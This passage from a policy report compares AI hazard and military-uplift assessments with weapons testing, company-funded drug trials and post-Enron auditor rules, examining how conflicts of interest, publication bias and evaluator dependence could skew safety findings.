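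Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes online publication as a legal obligation. Section 139 is less clear, because it requires the Director to give Congress a version of the report without limits on its distribution but does not mention a website. Congress can still see the office's findings and could publish them itself.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

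The testing office checks whether a weapon works for its owner, while a hazard assessment covers what a model would do for anyone who obtains it, so findings that are good for either one of these purposes may be poor for the other.

For example, suppose a model produces a usable attack plan in 10% of attempts. A weapons tester would fail it as too unreliable, but a hostile group could ask 20 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one usable plan is:

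1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

The group would still have to recognise the good plan, so amateurs would pose less danger than a trained staff. Even so, the weapons tester's report of "not effective" could falsely reassure the public.

The bias in weapons testing also differs from the bias in AI safety reports. The Army wanted the Sergeant York to pass, so an independent tester had to guard against overstated performance. Such a tester would also be a good check on what a developer tells military buyers. But in a safety report, the developer is more tempted to understate what its model can do, and a tester used to catching exaggeration might not check whether the model performed badly because the developer gave it poor tools or too little time.

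The two kinds of test also need different users. The law's definition of operational testing specifies "typical military users", and the armed forces have plenty of them. A hazard assessor needs people who resemble a hostile army or a militia, and has to decide which. The weapons law still shows that a legislature can specify the user in advance, which prevents a tester from choosing one after seeing the results.

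The checkpoint before full production has no exact equivalent in AI either. A faulty gun does limited damage while only 50 exist, but a developer can copy a model in minutes. The closest equivalent to low-rate production is a release to a small group of vetted customers, as with GPT-6 Cyber. Developers also change their models far more often than armies change their vehicles, so a test might be out of date before the report is finished.

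Finally, the Director works for the department that will use the weapon. This makes sense when the main danger is that soldiers will receive bad equipment, because the department has its own reason to prevent that. An assessor of military uplift inside the Pentagon would depend on one of the developers' customers for staff and money, and that customer has less reason to worry about groups that threaten only other countries.

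### Have developers replaced defence safety standards?

Heidy Khlaaf, who objected to the Pentagon paying AI companies to forecast their own risks, makes a broader argument about who sets safety standards in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025). The paper starts from the question "How safe is safe enough?" An engineer can estimate how often a machine will kill someone but can't calculate how many deaths are acceptable, because that depends on what the public values and what it gets in return.

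Their model is the nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on civilian reactors, proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to a yearly risk of death above about 1 in 10,000. In a town of 50,000 people who all faced the maximum risk, that would mean:

50,000 × 0.0001 = 5 deaths a year

Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West say that elected representatives, regulators and experts then set most American safety thresholds together, even during a nuclear arms race.

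Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no public body has done the same for AI, and that developers have set their own thresholds instead. The companies justify these thresholds by citing an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence. They have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and given them looser meanings. A military buyer who hears that a model has a safety case may believe it has passed the kind of examination required of a reactor or an aircraft. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that the armed forces will then rely on systems that fail unpredictably or that an enemy can tamper with.

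The Pentagon announced the four AI contracts in July 2025 but declined to say whether anyone had checked the models for military use before the awards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official said only that the department would assess both risks and opportunities during the prototype work. Khlaaf told the outlet that a proper assessment normally takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, also wanted a clearer answer about testing. But he thought trying the models out was fine, provided the government combined the companies' results with its own tests before relying on the models in operations.

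A developer could reply that it has replaced nothing. Defence standards deal mainly with harm from systems that fail, such as a missile that explodes in its launcher, while a frontier safety framework deals largely with the misuse of a working model. No defence standard said how much help a chatbot may give to a stranger who wants to make a nerve agent, so the companies had to write their own rules. Starr's method would not have helped them much, since it needs a known use and a reasonable estimate of how often things go wrong, and nobody has such an estimate for a militia with a chatbot.

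The developer could add that its framework does not bind the Pentagon, which can apply any standard to what it buys and already runs its own evaluations of Claude.

This reply is convincing about misuse by outsiders but less so about models that the armed forces use themselves. Defence standards already apply to those models, and a company's statement that its model is safe for the public is of little use to a commander who needs to know whether it will identify the right building. The reply also does not answer Khlaaf and Myers West's main complaint. Even if the companies were the first to write a threshold for chemical weapons or cyberattacks, they were still deciding how much danger other people should accept from a product they sell.

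The established defence standards they prefer depend on a Pentagon that is willing to enforce them. Hegseth ordered the cuts to the testing office seven weeks before the department announced the AI contracts. Even at full strength, the office might have had no formal role, because a $200 million prototype is far smaller than the weapons programmes that normally require the Director's report. The Director can designate smaller programmes as major ones for oversight, but would need staff to assess them.

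## What do company-funded drug trials show?

The Pentagon's testing office supervises tests that the armed forces run on their own weapons. Drug regulation relies on a similar arrangement with private companies. The company that hopes to sell a drug pays for the trials and is responsible for running them. The drug centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from limited research on standards, according to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*.

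### What the regulator does

A company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to test the drug on people, in three phases with growing numbers of volunteers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. The FDA sees the plan for each trial before it starts, and usually discusses the design of the most important ones with the company. After the trials, the company submits its data to the FDA, where a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists reviews it. The statisticians often rerun the analysis using individual patients' records, and inspectors visit some of the trial clinics.

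So a drug company can't skip the trials, decide alone whether they succeeded, or sell the drug without permission. An AI developer makes all the equivalent decisions about military uplift on its own. But the drug company still recruits the patients, collects the data and proposes most of the design, mainly because trials are expensive. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and industry pays for an estimated 70% of all trials, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024).

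The FDA also gets much of its money from the companies it regulates. Industry fees provided 49% of its $7 billion budget in the 2025 financial year, and about 70% of the budget for human drugs, according to the FDA (2026). The agency negotiates with manufacturers over both the fees and the targets for how quickly it will review their applications, and Congress renews the arrangement every five years.

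This is also a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine committee's definition, because the FDA owes patients a careful review and needs the companies to agree to the next round of fees. A company pays for its application whether or not the FDA approves the drug, so approval doesn't earn the agency more money. The targets are for review speed, and a reviewer short of time is probably more likely to miss a problem than to ignore one.

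### Does funding change the findings?

Researchers have compared company-funded trials with other trials for decades. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that made this comparison in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

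Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of other trials found that a product worked, about 64% of company-funded trials would do so. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They also found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company-funded trials than in other trials.

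The usual checks on trial quality did not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-funded and other trials in how researchers assigned patients to groups, whether they kept track of those who left, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Company-funded trials did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who receives the drug. Someone using a standard checklist would therefore have rated the company-funded trials at least as highly as the rest.

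The review has much less evidence on harms. Only four papers compared how often company-funded and other trials reported harms in a way that favoured the product, and their combined result is compatible with a large difference in either direction. A hazard assessment is a study of harm, so the stronger evidence on how well drugs work may not apply to it.

Companies might also get better results because they test better drugs. To rule this out, Oostrom compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials that someone else funded.

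Across the antidepressants and antipsychotics studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer was involved in the trial. Most of this difference came from publication bias, because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen different patients, doses or trial lengths for the same comparison, though the trials may have differed in ways she could not observe.

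### The trials that journals left out

Publication bias is hard to detect from journals alone because they don't show which trials went unpublished. The FDA's files make it visible because a company seeking approval must submit its unsuccessful trials along with the successful ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used those files to check what had happened to 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

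| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The published articles presented 48 of 51 trials as positive, or 94%, while the FDA had judged only 38 of 74 positive, or 51%. The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did, and one drug look 69% more effective.

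Turner and colleagues relied on their own judgment to classify 11 articles as giving a positive impression of trials the FDA had not considered positive. They also could not determine whether disappointing results went unpublished because companies did not submit them or because journals rejected them.

Vilazodone, a later antidepressant, is one example. By the time the FDA approved it in 2011, companies had run seven trials comparing it with a placebo, a pill with no active drug. The FDA judged two of them positive, and only those two appeared in journals, so journal readers saw only successes.

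An AI developer could likewise run seven uplift studies of a model and publish only the two that found the least uplift, and nobody outside the company would have a list of the other five.

### Bias without fraud

A company can influence a trial's result without inventing data, for example through its choice of comparator, meaning what patients in the other group receive. In most of the company-funded trials in a 2006 overview, the other group got a placebo, another of the company's drugs or a different dose of the same drug, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Such trials may answer a reasonable question, but they don't show whether a rival's drug works better. Oostrom also found that companies tend to pick weaker drugs for comparison.

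The baseline in an uplift study corresponds to the comparator in a drug trial. A drug company wants its product to look much better than the comparator, but a developer writing a safety report usually wants the difference between its model and the baseline to be small.

A company could also influence a trial's results through its choice of dose. It could give patients too little of a rival's drug, making the drug less effective, or too much, causing more side effects. In an uplift study, the dose is how much help participants get from the model. A participant who gets one day with a model that refuses half their questions receives a smaller dose than one who gets two months with a model that answers everything, plus training in how to use it.

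Researchers also have to choose an endpoint, the outcome that counts as success. The companies behind the antidepressant desvenlafaxine ran two trials that the FDA judged negative. The only article about them combined the two and accounted differently for patients who had dropped out, according to a 2022 follow-up to the 2008 paper by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues. With the new method, the combined result was positive. The article also reported the negative results for each trial, but not until the fifth page of its results section. In an uplift study of military planning, the endpoint could be a finished plan, the hours saved or the share of plans that an officer would accept, and each could lead to a different conclusion.

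Finally, a sponsor decides which questions to fund. *The intersections of industry* describes an analysis of research sponsored by the food industry, in which 40% of projects dealt with lack of physical activity and 10% with highly processed food. Even if every project was honest and well designed, together they could have left readers with a distorted idea of why people become ill. An AI developer may create a similar distortion if it carefully tests whether its models can help with biological weapons but never tests whether they can help with drones.

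### Did registration help?

The main remedy was registration. Before a trial starts, researchers describe it in a public database and name its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge success. They can't later hide that the trial took place, and readers can see if they switched to a more flattering outcome. The United States opened its database, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005, and Congress required it by law for many trials in 2007.

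*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that received funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published later.

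None of the earlier trials had registered before publishing, but all 25 later ones had. Twelve of those 25 reported a significant benefit on an outcome related to heart disease other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, almost half of the later trials could have claimed success.

Registration may not explain all of the difference between the earlier and later results. Every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every later one was registered, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Treatment for heart disease had also improved, which could have made it harder for a new drug to add much benefit. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out a shift away from placebo comparisons as an explanation, since these were about as common in the later trials as in the earlier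 ones.

An analysis of 55 trials found no link between company co-funding and positive results, although many articles on the earlier trials didn't disclose their funding. Of the 25 later trials, 23 received money or free medicine from industry, and most of those still found no benefit. Public money was the main funding for all 55 trials, so the earlier results suggest that scientists can favour positive findings even without a product to sell. An independent evaluator of AI models could have a similar bias towards striking results.

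In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged half of them positive, about the same share as in the earlier study, and all 15 appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, researchers published 7 (47%) in a way that matched the FDA's verdict, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six remained unpublished, five of them the vilazodone trials. The remaining two were the desvenlafaxine trials that researchers published as one positive article.

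Journals' exaggeration of the drugs' effects also fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05 on a standard scale. The drugs' real advantage over a placebo was about 0.24 on the same scale. The exaggeration was roughly zero when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, and they found no reporting bias for the two newest drugs. Four drugs are a small sample, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of the improvement even without new rules.

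Oostrom found that sponsorship had a smaller effect on reported efficacy after journals began to require registration, and a smaller effect in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Together, the three studies make it likely that registration helped, though none is an experiment.

The law would probably have helped more if the government had enforced it. By 2022, companies and universities that failed to report results had run up more than $5 billion in fines that the government had not collected. Registration also can't fix a poorly designed trial. A company can register a trial that compares its drug with a weak rival, follow its plan exactly and publish a misleading result on time.

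### A registered trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study run much like a drug trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

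The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the participants with AI, 4 of 77 succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 without it.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

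Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant by the usual standard. A developer could quote the first row to play down the danger, or the last row to sell a laboratory assistant. But Hong and colleagues registered the primary outcome before the participants began, so readers know they did not pick it to suit the data.

The researchers registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started. Once the trial was over, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material to reach it. A change like that could easily change a result, but the researchers still didn't know which participants had used AI, so they could not tell which group the lower figure would favour.

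The trial could not rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

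Two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, funded this trial together with the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped with the study's design and operations. Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer appears in a paper's acknowledgements, and by that standard the models' makers sponsored this trial. Hong and colleagues declared no competing interests.

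The funders had no authority over the design, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. The board had a good purpose, which was to consider whether the results might help someone dangerous, but it also gave an industry body a say in whether the public would see them.

There is no sign that the Forum used its position to influence the findings. The article describes at length the evidence that AI gave a modest benefit, and a sponsor hoping for reassurance would have preferred to leave that evidence out.

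### What is different about AI

A drug company has to prove that its product works, so a weak trial usually hurts the company's case. A developer in the United States doesn't need an agency's approval to release a general AI model, and a weak uplift study can help the developer, because "we found no significant uplift" sounds reassuring even if the study had little chance of detecting any.

Suppose that a model triples people's chance of completing a dangerous task, from 5% to 15%. With 20 people in each group, a study using the same kind of statistical test as Hong and colleagues would find a significant difference only about 9% of the time. With 200 in each group, it would find one more than 90% of the time. A developer could choose the small study in good faith because it is cheaper, register it, publish it promptly and still mislead readers. Registration is less effective against missed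 effects like this than against false successes in drug company trials.

AI also has no approval gate, so nobody has to hand over the complete set of studies. The FDA gets a company's failed trials because the company can't sell the drug without submitting them. A register would be easier to evade in AI, where a developer can run a study on its own staff and lose nothing by never reporting the result.

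AI models also change much faster than drugs. Prozac is still the same molecule that the FDA approved in 1987, so a trial from the 1990s remains relevant. During Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, participants gained access to a new model from OpenAI and another from Anthropic. The article appeared six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released several more.

Drug researchers can recruit the kind of patients who will later take the drug, but nobody can recruit a hostile army or a militia for an uplift study. Paid undergraduates working four hours a day may give up sooner than people with a cause. The average result also matters less in an uplift study than in a drug trial. A drug that helps 1 patient in 200 is usually a poor drug, but a model that lets 1 user in 200 build a dangerous weapon could be a disaster. If 1 person in 200 succeeded with the model and 1 in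 1,000 without it, a trial with 75 people in each group would most likely produce no successes and so show no difference.

The remedy for publication bias in medicine is to publish every trial, but publishing some uplift studies would be reckless. A detailed account of how a model helped people guide drones past a jammer would help anyone who wanted to do the same. A developer could also cite this kind of danger to withhold a result that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference without seeing the result. The FDA can read trial reports that never appear in a journal, and Turner and colleagues used its records to find the missing antidepressant trials. No US agency has a comparable file of unpublished uplift studies.

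## What do the auditor rules adopted after Enron show?

An American company that sells shares to the public must hire and pay a private outside firm to audit its accounts. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion when they decide what the company is worth, so the auditor owes them an honest judgment, but it depends on the company for income. An outside evaluator who tests an AI model at the developer's invitation is in a similar position.

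### Enron and Arthur Andersen

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). If Andersen had refused to approve the accounts, it could have lost both fees. Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the newspaper, "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." He added that an auditor who goes along with everything could end up in jail, and that nobody yet knew enough to tell whether the fees had influenced Andersen's judgment.

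Andersen's staff knew that Enron was a risky client. Enron had moved debts and losses into partnerships, and its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, was earning money from one of them. At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, according to an email that Fox News (2015) quotes. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and concluded that Andersen could manage the risks, and Andersen kept the client. That August, Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, told Andersen that she had serious concerns about the deals. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December.

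Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked for Andersen. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Andersen earned more than $8 billion worldwide in 2000, so Enron supplied less than 1% of its revenue, about as small as the government's share of Anthropic's revenue. The audit still failed. Enron was far more important to Andersen's Houston office, and more important still to the partner in charge of the account, whose career depended on it. A developer's defence revenue could similarly be a small share of the company's total but very important to the team that sells to the Pentagon. The risk to the safety judgment depends on whether that team has any influence over it.

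In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The firm gave up its American auditing licences, and although the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, its reputation never recovered, according to The Washington Times. Andersen had risked a business worth $8 billion a year for $52 million. Even if it counted only one year's lost revenue, it should have resigned as auditor once it put the chance of ruin above:

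$52 million ÷ $8 billion ≈ 0.65%

Either Andersen's partners thought the chance of being caught was smaller than that, or the people deciding did not weigh the whole firm's interests. Both could happen at an AI developer, so a large penalty may deter less than the payoff model implies.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In 2000, before Enron collapsed, Arthur Levitt, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), proposed barring firms from both auditing and consulting for the same client. Members of Congress threatened the SEC's funding, and thirteen senators led the pressure on Levitt, according to Cray's *Who Killed the SEC's "Double-Dipping" Rule?*. Cray, who writes for an advocacy magazine, suggests that money from Andersen and Enron influenced the senators, but this is hard to prove. The SEC settled for a weaker rule that required companies to disclose how much they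 paid their auditors for other work.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after large frauds at Enron and then at the telephone company WorldCom. Most of its rules for auditors correspond to a failure at Andersen.

| Rule | What the Act requires | The problem at Andersen |
|---|---|---|
| Banned services | An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit | Andersen earned more from other work than from the audit |
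| Partner rotation | The partner leading the audit, and the partner reviewing it, must step aside after five years | Long, close relationships |
| Waiting period | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance staff worked on that audit for the firm in the past year | Andersen staff moved to senior jobs at Enron |
| Audit committee | Independent directors, instead of managers, hire, pay and oversee the auditor | Managers could push out an auditor who objected |
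| Public inspection | A new oversight board registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them | The profession largely policed itself |

The ban on other services has limits. An auditor can still sell tax advice, for example, if the audit committee approves it beforehand.

Under the Act, companies still pay their own auditors. The audit committee, rather than the managers whose figures are being audited, chooses the auditor, but its members are directors of the same company, and the auditor still wants them to renew the contract. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change audit firms regularly, which would have limited the value of pleasing any one client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that Congress did not adopt the idea, and say they knew of no reform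 anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

Listed companies must pay a fee towards the oversight board's budget, but they can't choose who inspects their auditors or withhold the fee if they dislike the findings. Congress therefore separated payment from choice for the inspectors, but it still let companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### Do other fees make auditors more lenient?

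The SEC's disclosure rule gave researchers data to test whether consulting fees affect audits. They cannot observe an auditor's state of mind, so they look for signs of leniency in the audited accounts.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, looked at two signs that managers may have adjusted a company's profits. One was whether profits were very close to expectations, since managers who fall slightly short may be tempted to adjust the figures. The other was the size of "discretionary accruals", which are income or costs that a company records before any cash changes hands and that its ordinary business does not seem to explain. Companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more of both signs, while companies that paid more for the audit itself showed less. Share prices also fell slightly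 when companies disclosed high fees for other services.

In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) used a different measure and found no such effect. They examined "going concern" opinions, in which an auditor warns that a client may soon go out of business. Clients hate these warnings because they may scare lenders and suppliers. Auditors who earned large consulting fees were no less likely to issue them, and audit fees and total fees made no difference either. DeFond and colleagues think auditors' fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation outweighed the fees.

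Both findings could be correct. If a company fails a month after its auditor declared it healthy, the mistake is obvious and investors are likely to sue. Accruals are estimates, and an auditor who accepts one at the flattering end of the range will seldom face consequences. Fees could therefore bias auditors' judgments about accruals without affecting their judgments about whether a company is healthy. But neither study was an experiment, and a fast-growing company may both buy more consulting and have unusual accruals even if its auditor is strict.

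Choosing a baseline for an uplift test is more like an auditor's decision to accept an accrual than a decision to issue a going-concern warning, because several answers are defensible and few outsiders will ever check.

Evidence on whether the Act helped is also indirect. At smaller audit firms, clients that supplied a large share of the firm's fees had larger abnormal accruals before 2002 but not afterwards. Sarbanes-Oxley may have caused the change, but auditors may also have become more careful after seeing Andersen collapse.

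### Can auditors be biased without knowing it?

Threats of fines and prison work best on people who know they are doing something wrong. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction". One explanation is that self-interest affects people automatically, while professional duty takes conscious thought, so people reach the self-interested answer first and mistake it for an honest opinion.

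*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people believe their own biased judgments by comparing participants' public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with someone who had a stake in the answer easily influenced both, even when participants had a clear incentive to be objective. If participants had merely been trying to please, their private judgments should have been more accurate than their public statements. The private judgments were consistent with the public statements, which suggests that participants had convinced themselves.

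A laboratory study can't show how large the effect would be among trained auditors, who must follow professional standards and can lose their licences. But it suggests that asking an evaluator to sign a declaration of independence will achieve little, because a biased evaluator could sign it sincerely.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, to randomly assign auditors to factories. Nobody has done this with large American companies.

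Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the factory and the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Gujarat already had several rules like those in Sarbanes-Oxley. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports. Yet before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind. With fees that low, some auditors were presumably inventing readings instead of taking them.

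#### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
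- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories in the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

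#### What happened

Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% broke it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it.

| Measure | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
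| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The first three rows cover all the air and water pollutants. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them, since auditors in the reformed system still reported far too many particle readings just below the limit.

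The factories also cut their pollution. When the researchers measured it again about six months after the last audit visits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because an honest report was much more likely to bring a severe penalty for the dirtiest factories. The regulator took its harshest actions, such as threatening closure or cutting off electricity, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but rarely against factories slightly over a limit.

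Some audit firms worked under the existing system and the reform at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reform. The same firm reported more truthfully or less truthfully depending on who had chosen and paid it, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

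#### What the experiment can't settle

The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency if factories can choose them, and they can take a bribe on top of the higher fee if nobody repeats their measurements. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change had its own effect, but the timing is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

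The experiment also lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. Around 30% of the factories submitted no audit in a typical year. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and had a benefit of $7,300, but they say these estimates are far from definitive.

Better incentives made auditors in Gujarat much more accurate, but in the laboratory an incentive to be objective did not remove the bias. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that many Gujarat auditors knew their readings were false, especially if they had never taken any, and people can stop lying when they no longer gain from it. Someone who sincerely believes a biased judgment isn't knowingly lying, so if bias at AI developers is mostly sincere, paying for accuracy would help less there than it did in Gujarat. Random assignment might still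 help, because it weakens the affiliation that causes the bias.

### A developer's in-house team

The staff who test a developer's models for dangerous capabilities resemble a company's internal auditors. They know the product well and can see drafts and failed tests, but they work for the organisation they are judging.

Internal auditors can be very effective. At WorldCom in 2002, an internal audit team under Cynthia Cooper found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which made its profits look much larger. The finance chief asked her to delay the review, but she took the matter to the board's audit committee, and WorldCom soon announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. Arthur Andersen, the company's outside auditor, had missed the fraud.

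Cooper needed to be able to report her findings to someone the finance chief did not control. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less protection, because the company's leadership appoints its members. A stronger arrangement, based on Sarbanes-Oxley, would have independent directors appoint the safety team's leaders, set their pay and meet with them without managers present. This would prevent managers from quietly replacing the team, though they could still overrule it on a release.

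Independent directors are a weaker safeguard for assessments of military uplift than for financial accounts. Shareholders lose money when a company hides its losses, so directors who look after shareholders have a reason to want accurate accounts. If a company understates how much its model helps a militia, other people bear most of the harm, and shareholders may gain from an earlier release. A board would need members who have a duty to the public as well as to shareholders.

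### Outside evaluators who need access

An outside evaluator may refuse a developer's money and still depend on the developer. To test a model properly before release, the evaluator needs early access and enough free credits to run thousands of tests. The developer decides who gets access and credits, and whether to invite the same evaluator next time. An evaluator whose reputation depends on testing the newest models would lose much of its influence if the invitations stopped, and it knows this even if the developer never makes a threat.

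A central fund to pay evaluators would therefore solve only part of the problem. Factories in Gujarat could not turn away their assigned auditors, but an AI developer could keep a fully paid evaluator from starting work by denying it access. To copy the experiment, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator and grant it access, and the developer would have to be unable to remove the evaluator or cut off its access because of a bad result.

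Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. If a second team repeated a random 20% of an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator had shaded five results, the chance of rechecking at least one of them would be:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Automated tests are easy to repeat as long as the developer keeps the same version of the model and its settings. Human studies are harder to repeat. Rerunning an eight-week laboratory trial takes another eight weeks and a new group of volunteers, and the results can easily differ by chance even if both trials were run honestly.

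Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the experiment's first year and 34 in its second, but few organisations can test frontier models, and fewer still employ people who understand missiles or military planning and can handle secret material. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's books, and the same reasoning applies to evaluators who have to learn a developer's systems.

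Evaluators could adopt some of the Sarbanes-Oxley rules without a regulator. An evaluator could refuse to judge safeguards it had helped design, just as an auditor may not keep the books it audits. It could also stop assessing a developer for a year after one of its testers took a senior job there. The second rule would be hard to follow in a small field where people often move between evaluators and developers, but an evaluator could at least publish such moves.

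### Auditing without an agreed standard

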